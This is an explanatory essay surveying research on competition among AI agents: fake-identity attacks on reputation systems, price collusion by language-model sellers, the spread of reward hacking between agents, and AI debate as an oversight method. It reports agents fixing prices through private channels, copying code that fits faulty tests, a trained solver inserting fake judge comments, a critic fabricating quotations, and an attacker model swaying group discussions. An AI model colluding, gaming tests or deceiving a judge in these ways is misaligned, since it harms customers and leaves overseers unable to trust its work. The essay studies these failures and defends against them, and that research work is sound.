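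The rival systems may have been easy to beat. The puzzle took only five seconds, so one processor could create 300 identities in 25 minutes. If everyone had one vote, the fakes would hold 23 percent, too few to block a decision if all the honest participants voted correctly. The rival systems' poor results must therefore also reflect mistakes by honest participants or other weaknesses in those systems. Jia and colleagues report most results from single runs, which don't show how much the figures would vary.

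The starting reputation offers only modest protection. An established honest participant has a reputation of at least 0.85, so a new fake participant's vote counts for up to 59 percent as much. To block decisions against 1,000 such honest participants, an attacker would need 838 fakes, compared with 493 if everyone had one equal vote. Much of the protection must therefore come from the system's other rules, which make a new identity wait 100 cycles before it can take part in the most important votes and bar it from sensitive decisions until it has a record.

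Waiting doesn't stop an attacker who behaves well first. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this strategy but didn't test it. Under their formula, old results lose 5 percent of their weight each round. A participant with a long perfect record who then fails every check would still have a reputation above 0.5 after 13 rounds and could vote for 23 rounds, because the system excludes only participants whose reputation is 0.3 or below.

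The method also needs a standard for judging results. Test images have known labels, but grant proposals don't, and Jia and colleagues say open-ended tasks would need another way to decide what counts as a good result. Fortytwo has the models rank one another. Song and colleagues excluded peer ranking from their market because it gives participants a reason to form cartels and mark down outsiders.

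### Limiting losses through trust links

Reputations based on reviews are especially easy to fake. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues of public registries on three blockchains where AI agents rate one another. The study flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as likely members of coordinated campaigns, based on where their accounts first got money. A single top rating, which cost about 0.25 to 5.5 cents to post, was enough to lift a typical agent above the study's threshold for trust.

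Zhang and colleagues propose a system that limits payments based on trust between agents. Each agent sets a maximum amount for every other agent it trusts directly, and a payment must follow a chain of these links with enough unused capacity. Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest one with $10. The dishonest agent can create a thousand fakes and declare unlimited trust among them, but every payment from an honest agent must still cross one of the two $10 links, so the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any time.

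In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, this method kept the possible loss the same, while a rule that set spending limits by counting good reviews let 10,000 fakes multiply it by 10,000. An earlier system called SumUp used the same idea as this method to limit votes, which is closer to what a grant contest would need.

The system also blocks many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Out of 100 sample payments, 44 were impossible because the links between buyer and seller couldn't carry the amount. Limits on the length and number of chains blocked more, so only 50 went through under the most generous settings and 13 under the tightest. In artificial networks where every agent had six links, nearly all the payments went through under generous settings. A newcomer with no links can join by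 paying an entry fee, which buys an equal amount of trust from a set of agents that the system assumes to be honest.

The $20 limit applies only at a given moment. When a buyer reports a successful purchase, the system adds the price to the amount that buyer trusts the seller with. A seller who does $100 of honest work for each of 50 buyers raises the limit by $5,000 and can then cheat them all. If a buyer doesn't notice the fraud before the feedback deadline, the system restores the trusted amount and the seller can cheat that buyer again.

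## Experiments on collusion and copied cheating among AI agents

AI competitors can stop competing without being told to, whereas fake accounts and planted instructions require someone who wants to manipulate the result. Suppose five AI sellers all charge $2 for the same service. They may have exchanged messages and settled on the price (explicit agreement). Each may have concluded separately that a price cut would only provoke the others (parallel behaviour without agreement). Or four of them may have copied the fifth (imitation). The prices look the same in all three cases, but a ban on messages would prevent only the explicit agreement.

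### A market that rewards undercutting

Most of the pricing experiments use the same simulated market. In every period, each seller sets a price p for a product that costs $1 to make. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where the sum covers all the sellers and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47. At that price, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which gives the two the highest combined profit, is $1.92. For every 100 potential customers, each seller earns about $22 per period at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price.

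In theory, extra competitors make high prices harder to sustain. If two sellers both charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.65, that seller earns $41 and the other earns $20. If the other then charges the competitive price forever, the first gains $7 once but loses nearly $12 in every later period. The cut pays only if the seller values a dollar in the next period at less than about 39 cents today. This threshold rises to 56 cents with four sellers and 75 cents with ten, because a seller who undercuts more rivals takes customers from all of them.

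### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested competing pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from its own profits what each price is worth in each situation. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

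Economists have disputed what this means. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites work showing that such prices can arise because the programs stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Programs that use other learning methods usually end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven methods other than Q-learning in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. But pairs of the slower methods typically needed about 600,000 periods, which is 68 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

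### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models can set sensible prices without this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents weren't given the demand formula or told that their competitor was a computer.

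Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version added that pricing below the competitor typically increases sales. Agents given this version charged $1.69 on average over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The other version told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". Those agents charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit. In 20 out of 20 tests, agents given this second version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from emphasis rather than information.

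The result has held with newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices, the average price was $1.79.

Wording also affected bids in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often kept almost none of that value as profit, while those reminded that lower bids mean higher profits kept 11.5 percent each, so the auctioneer lost about 23 percent of the item's value. An institution that asks AI suppliers to bid for a contract risks overpaying for the same reason.

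### Did the agents fear a price war?

The agents' notes suggest that they were trying to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by about 4 cents. Erasing the notes can't explain both changes, so the content of the plans must have affected the price.

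Actual retaliation was mild. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the instructions that led to higher prices charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and an agent with the other instructions charged only 0.2 cents less. These figures come from ordinary price movements, so they may understate how the agents would respond to a sudden large cut. Still, the agents seem to have been much less ready to start a price war than their worry about one would suggest.

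### Do more sellers bring prices down?

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers, using a small open model from DeepSeek and ten runs for each market size. They report that prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. They conclude that more competitors break up collusion.

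However, they measured every increase from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises, so recalculating both from the demand formula changes the results.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 100% |
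| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 26% |

Four sellers charged 23 percent more than the competitive price, about the same markup as two sellers. Five charged 15 percent more, but this is an underestimate because they never settled on a common price, and the $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final period. Prices rose with a third seller and fell with a fourth and fifth, but even with five they stayed above the competitive level.

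### Impatient sellers and mixed models

Sellers who care only about the current period have no reason to fear a price war. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to ignore future profits, prices fell to the competitive level. When they told only one agent to do so, the average price was $1.62. Fish and colleagues gave agents a gentler instruction, that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at $1.69. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

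A lower price doesn't always mean sellers are cooperating less successfully. Keppo and colleagues repeated the patience test with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged $2.31, and a patient agent paired with an impatient one charged $2.00, both above the monopoly price. At $2.31, so many customers leave that each seller earns only about $24, barely more than under competition. At $2.00, each earns $33. Making one seller impatient therefore lowered the price but probably increased the sellers' profits.

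Using different models is the remedy closest to Buterin's argument for an open market, and Lee tested it most directly. Four sellers ran on cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in eleven combinations, with 20 runs of each. Four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, four Gemini sellers 72 percent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level.

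Markets that mixed models captured 31 percent on average and single-model markets 40 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Markets with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92 percent, more than either model achieved alone. The market with one seller of each kind captured only 2 percent on average, but this drop is no longer statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures. An institution therefore can't assume that suppliers using different companies' models will compete.

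Lee's results also show that high prices may need little strategy. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 in every run, before seeing any other price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at $3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Identical prices can therefore come from a shared habit, like the correlated errors of models that answer questions separately.

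### From matching prices to agreeing on them

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers put three to eight agents in a pricing game and gave them a private channel. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

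Matching prices don't prove collusion, since fierce competition may also lead sellers to the same price. An investigator would have to compare the price with the cost, or change one seller's price and watch how the others respond. But the experiment shows that agents can match prices without a private channel, and that when they have one, they may use it to fix prices without anyone suggesting it.

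Telling agents not to collude works in some experiments. Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini agents charged about $1.04, close to cost, when given this instruction. But according to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion between pairs of firms choosing how much of each product to sell, while outside enforcement did. A market operator also can't easily check what instructions submitters give their agents.

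### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sellers who keep prices high each decide based on their own profit, but agents can also pick up a forbidden method from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. About 80 percent of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

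Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

In Vaid's experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among agents who later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

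The accepted label had a large effect on copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Agents seem to take both permission and a working method from the record, and they still have the method after a rejection.

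Not every model copied. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied far more than an OpenAI model, so which models copy most may depend on the task.

To test whether cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even those that saw a cheat's code.

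Warnings also worked better before a cheat had been accepted. After one warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied an accepted one.

### If submitters can see the winning entries

Vaid's agents saw a rival's method and proof that it scored well, and many contests publish the same kind of information. Deep Funding required write-ups from its prizewinners, and its entrants copied published answers as soon as they could.

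Suppose 20 submitters enter a contest with a flaw in its scoring, and each has a 7 percent chance of finding and using the flaw alone. If nobody can see the other entries, typically one or two will use it, too few to have much effect on the median. If the organiser publishes high-scoring entries after the first round, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one of them uses the flaw. If 94 percent of the other submitters then copy it, the median will almost certainly be wrong. With 100 submitters, the chance that somebody finds the flaw is over 99 percent. Adding competitors therefore makes a wrong median more likely when entries are public, but less likely when they are secret.

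The risk in real contests could be lower than in Vaid's experiment. Vaid's agents were teammates, whereas a rival who finds a flaw has a reason to hide it. Their task also left no honest way to pass every test, while in most contests good work can win. A field that included many models like Claude Opus 5.5 would also copy less. But rivals may be more tempted to copy because they compete for a prize, which Vaid's agents didn't have.

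### Rules for agreement, parallel behaviour and imitation

Submitters' agents need a way to communicate to make explicit agreements, so an organiser can forbid private messages between them, keep records of permitted messages and penalise those who fix prices or coordinate entries. Antitrust law also focuses on agreements and, as Lee points out, generally requires one, which leaves a gap when sellers independently keep prices high.

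Agents that act in parallel without communicating leave no messages for the organiser to find, so the organiser has to change what agents can see or how much they earn by cutting prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, hiding rivals' prices and replacing detailed histories with summaries lowered language models' prices the most, though individual runs varied widely. Keppo and colleagues found that hiding the rival's past prices from one of two sellers lowered the average price from $1.80 to $1.58. A buyer can also send more business to the cheapest seller, or refuse to pay above a fixed maximum.

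Keeping prices secret suits a market where AI suppliers quote fees, but not a prediction market, where traders have to see the price to correct it. Keeping forecasts secret might also protect a forecasting contest from collusion. If bots saw one another's forecasts in every round, they could start submitting the shared compromise forecasts that earn a coalition extra money under many scoring rules, even without agreeing to. Two AI debaters who met repeatedly might also learn to challenge each other less. The pricing experiments didn't test either possibility.

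An organiser can limit imitation by keeping entries secret until the contest closes, as Metaculus does with forecasts, or by paying only for what an entry adds, as Numerai partly does. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive before then. In a repeated contest, the organiser also has to consider what agents remember. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent if they had started with an empty record. The 70 percent rate fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

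## AI debate: two competing advisers against one

An institution can also set AI agents against each other by rewarding one for exposing the other's mistakes. This is the idea behind AI debate, which allows an unusually direct test of whether competition makes manipulation harder. A judge who knows less than the AI hears either one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, or two advisers who argue for opposite answers. Researchers call the one-adviser arrangement consultancy. If competition helps, the judge should be right more often with two advisers.

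### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to tell

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements before a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent gains whatever the other loses. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

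In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, not every argument for and against each place.

Another example shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below about a billion, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice also gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half the same way, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. In theory, a judge with modest computing power can settle an enormous class of problems this way,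 if the judge makes no mistakes and both debaters play perfectly.

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on a simple image task that involved no language. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a weak image classifier. With four pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges, who may accept a false statement because they already believe it.

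### When only the advisers have read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave language models a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. The judges saw the question but not the story. Two debaters argued for three rounds with up to 150 words a turn, while a lone consultant had 300, so the judges read the same amount either way. A tool marked which quotations came from the story.

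Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after hearing one consultant and 60 percent with no adviser. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 percent of the time under the same three conditions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 percent of the time. The AI judges' 54 percent accuracy means they believed truthful consultants only 8 percentage points more often than untruthful ones.

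Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive advisers made judges more accurate in debate, because the debater with the right answer benefited more from the selection, but less accurate in consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which introduced the comparison with consultancy, had found the same pattern when skilled people replaced weak AI advisers.

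Some of the damage from persuasive consultants may have occurred because the AI judge was too easily persuaded. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael said that the judge in one earlier experiment sided with the consultant about 90 percent of the time. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge. According to Michael, debate was still the only method tested in which stronger advisers significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

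These results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. A foundation that used debate to award grants would likewise need records that both sides could cite and neither could alter.

### People who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on contested claims about COVID-19, such as how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. The AI advisers could cite scientific sources that the judges didn't have.

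*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 human judges on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. About half of the judges began with the correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after the judges heard the advice.

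| Judges | One adviser | Two advisers |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |

In the COVID-19 study, the second adviser mainly helped people who were already right keep their answer. Among judges with mainstream views who started with the correct answer, 13 percent abandoned it after a debate and 36 percent after hearing one adviser. When a lone adviser argued against judges who were correct, about half of them changed their minds. The sceptics also ended up more accurate with two advisers (69.0 percent) than with one (64.3 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

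The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the 16-point improvement suggests. The debate group began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of the gain may only reflect an unluckily low starting score. With roughly 100 judges in each condition, the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments after the debate, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

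Human judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to shape the reader's first impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

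That figure probably overstates the weakness of a real debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the side that used the trick and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to expose it. Exposure might have helped, since participants who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for other participants. The researchers also kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

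Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the study used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so the difference may come from those two being easier. An organiser can avoid any effect of speaking order by having both sides submit their statements at the same time.

### When the judge can see everything

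In the story experiment, the debaters helped largely by supplying facts that the judge lacked. A second adviser helps less reliably when the judge can already see the relevant material. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the methods on a wider range of tasks. On tasks with no hidden text, debate gave a small advantage or none over a judge answering alone. Stronger debaters still tended to make the judge more accurate.

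The AI judges tested by Carro and colleagues probably knew many of the facts from training, so an adviser could add little, but a persuasive one could talk them out of many correct answers. Debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate with one adviser or two, although the drop after debate could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

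In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a second adviser helps. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike the consultants in the other experiments, the lone adviser argued for its own answer, so it never had to defend one it thought was wrong.

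Debate raised scores by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of adviser and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one pairing.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A large difference in general ability wasn't enough. In one unsuccessful pairing, the adviser could solve 65 percent of the problems alone and the judge 52 percent, while in a successful pairing the gap was smaller, at 74 and 65 percent. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an institution can test for both conditions with its own judge before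 relying on a debate. The debate may also not need to be long, since further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement.

### What happens when advisers train to win

In most of these experiments, the advisers used the persuasive skills they already had. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave advisers a chance to learn to fool the judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when the judge, a weaker Gemini model, accepted its answer. The judge didn't have the correct answers and didn't learn during training.

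In the debate version, a critic attacked each solution before the judge voted eight times. If a share r of the votes accepted the solution, the solver received r and the critic 1 − r. The same model played the solver and the critic under different instructions.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 percent of its answers. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent, compared with a peak of 72.6 for the solver alone, and then held up much better as training continued. That stability matters more than the two-point gain, because an organiser with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

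The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won nearly every case by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debaters trained without such restrictions will probably learn to fool the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Competition therefore removed the solver's easy way to cheat but gave the critic a reason to cheat, and the organiser had to control both.

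The research group Arcadia Alignment studied a substitute for training that takes less compute. It generated 50 answers to each question and favoured those that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but choosing the critic's most damaging attacks made almost no further difference.

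Kenton and colleagues, however, reported that critics that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic. The difference may come from how much the solver practices against the critic. Arcadia's method only picks among answers that the model already produces, and its tests covered just 28 questions. Over long training, a solver can learn what an unchanging critic tends to miss. An open contest with many rounds gives submitters the same opportunity, so its critics would probably have to keep improving as well.

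### An argument too large to check

Alice's count of prime numbers was easy to challenge because Bob could work out which half of the range was wrong. A dishonest debater can instead build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides all the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. For 999 of the ranges this is true, and for one it is false. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the claims is false. But no known method can find the divisor in a reasonable time, so he can't tell which one. If he must pick one range to challenge,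 he has a one-in-1,000 chance of picking the right one, and otherwise Alice wins.

A judge could run the same quick test here, but most disputes don't have one. An adviser who recommends a grant based on a thousand small estimates could hide one bad estimate in the same way, and Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

In the prover-estimator protocol, Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each part is to be true. In this example, he can say 99.9 percent for every range. Those estimates imply that one of the 1,000 claims is probably false, so Alice's argument fails without Bob having to find the flaw. To discredit him, Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is clearly wrong, but his estimate for any true claim is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error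 is at most 1/q² for q parts, or one in a million here.

This reply relies on computational indistinguishability, which here means that Alice lacks the computing power to tell Bob's estimates from the truth. The two debaters must therefore have roughly similar ability. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change its conclusion. If an honest Alice offers a correct proof with 1,000 essential steps, Bob can again say 99.9 percent for each. If the steps were independent, those estimates would give the whole proof only a 37 percent chance of being right, and Alice couldn't show that any single estimate was far off. An argument that rests on several strong, separate pieces of evidence would be stable. The judge must also be able to settle the small questions at the end. The experiments described above all used simpler forms of debate.

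### Two copies of one model

Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model as debaters, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both sides. Matching the debaters is useful because a much more capable debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues recommend identical models as an easy way to match the two sides. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover.

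But identical models share their errors, so one copy can't point out a flaw that both overlook. A debater from another company may help less than expected, since different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. An organiser who finds a model with different weaknesses still has to check that it is strong enough to answer the first model.

Two copies of a model might also want the same outcome. A zero-sum reward opposes their interests within the game, and Kenton and colleagues found that it had a strong effect. Their critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. This somewhat eases the worry that AI debaters who meet repeatedly will learn to go easy on each other, as AI sellers can learn not to undercut one another.

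In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The solver learned during training to ignore its instruction, because it could win more easily with correct answers, but the critic kept inventing errors. They call this a relatively mild test, since a goal acquired in earlier training might be harder to override than one given in a prompt.

In an open market, the debaters' owners can also have more at stake than the debate prize. Suppose the winner of a debate earns $100, but the owners of both debaters would each gain $5,000 if the foundation funds a certain project. The owners' total earnings are then not zero-sum, even though the prize is. Both owners do better if neither debater mentions the project's faults, so both advisers have the same reason to mislead the judge.

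### More than two debaters

Adding a third debater creates a new way to collude even if nobody has outside interests. Suppose three equally good debaters compete for $90, so each expects to earn $30. Two of them agree to support the same false answer and split the prize evenly. If their agreement convinces the judge 80 percent of the time, each expects $36. The payments still total $90, but the pair gains at the third debater's expense. Forecasters can form coalitions against outsiders in the same way.

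Rewarding all the debaters when they seem honest wouldn't solve this. Irving and colleagues point out that the organiser has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

One proposal is to keep the contest between pairs but use a new pair of agents at each step of the debate. The judge decides which of the two made the better statement. An agent at the seventh step then has no reason to defend a lie that another agent told at the second. But the judge must evaluate individual moves mid-argument, which can be much harder than deciding who won at the end.

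An open contest could use a simpler version that draws two submitters at random for each debate. With 20 honest submitters and one attacker who has five accounts, the attacker would control both sides in 3.3 percent of debates. With 200 honest submitters, that falls to 0.05 percent, so adding honest submitters helps a great deal. But if accounts are free and the attacker opens 80 against 20 honest submitters, the attacker would control both sides in 64 percent of debates. Random pairing therefore needs the same protection against fake identities as voting.

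### One bad participant in a group discussion

In some systems called "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers until they agree or run out of rounds. There are no opposing sides and often no judge. No model is rewarded for exposing a mistake, so these systems lack the incentive that Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on.

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) describes how an attacker can exploit a debate among models by having one of them argue for a wrong answer and try to persuade the rest. This model generates several arguments for that answer instead of relying on its first attempt. Over the rounds, a successful attack makes the group less accurate and brings more of its members into agreement with the attacker. An organiser who doesn't know the right answer would see only the growing agreement, and might take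 it as a good sign.

A misinformed participant can do harm without being skilled or malicious. Carro and colleagues also put AI judges into panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In some panels, they gave two judges a correct general belief about the subject and the third a false one. After the judges read a debate, the majority was right 92.6 percent of the time. When the three then had to discuss the question and reach a consensus, accuracy fell by almost 11 points, to 81.9 percent.

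Outnumbered members often gave in, whether or not they were right. When the discussion didn't have to end in agreement, 26 percent of lone judges who had the right answer abandoned it, while 18 percent of lone judges who had the wrong answer corrected it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) similarly reports that pressure from a majority makes agents less likely to correct errors by themselves.

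*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that discussion among models could reduce accuracy even when the more capable models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often switched from right answers to wrong ones because they tended to agree with the others' reasoning when they should have challenged it.

Larger groups have a mixed record. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), discussions among three agents resisted this slide into agreement better than discussions between two. Adding a judge also helped the pairs. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from increasing a panel from three judges to seven, but the panel's makeup mattered. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in seven-member panels that used several companies' models and different personas, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven identical models. Because the mixed panels varied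 both model and persona, the experiment can't separate their effects.

An organiser can keep the debate between advisers but have the judges vote without discussing the question. The three-member panels of identical models, including those with a misinformed majority, were right 53.8 percent of the time when the judges voted independently after the debate, compared with 44.0 percent when they had to reach a consensus. Discussion did not help human judges either. Those who discussed the question in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time beforehand and 62.2 percent afterwards.

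## A theorem on competition among misaligned AI providers

Each AI debater tries to get the judge to pick it as the winner. Companies that sell AI models often care more about what the customer does next, such as which product she buys. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model this case, extending debate beyond two opposed players. They prove that a user can do about as well with several biased models as with one that fully shares her goals, provided that the biases differ in the right way.

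### The condition on the providers' interests

The user has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y, which determines how good each action is. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment without knowing for certain what is wrong with the patient. The AI models have information that would help the user choose.

Each provider first commits to a model, a fixed rule for what to say at every point in a conversation. The user sees what the providers have released, talks to the models and then acts. Her action affects every provider, including those whose models she didn't use. The theorem describes Nash equilibria, situations in which no provider could do better by releasing a different model while the others keep theirs.

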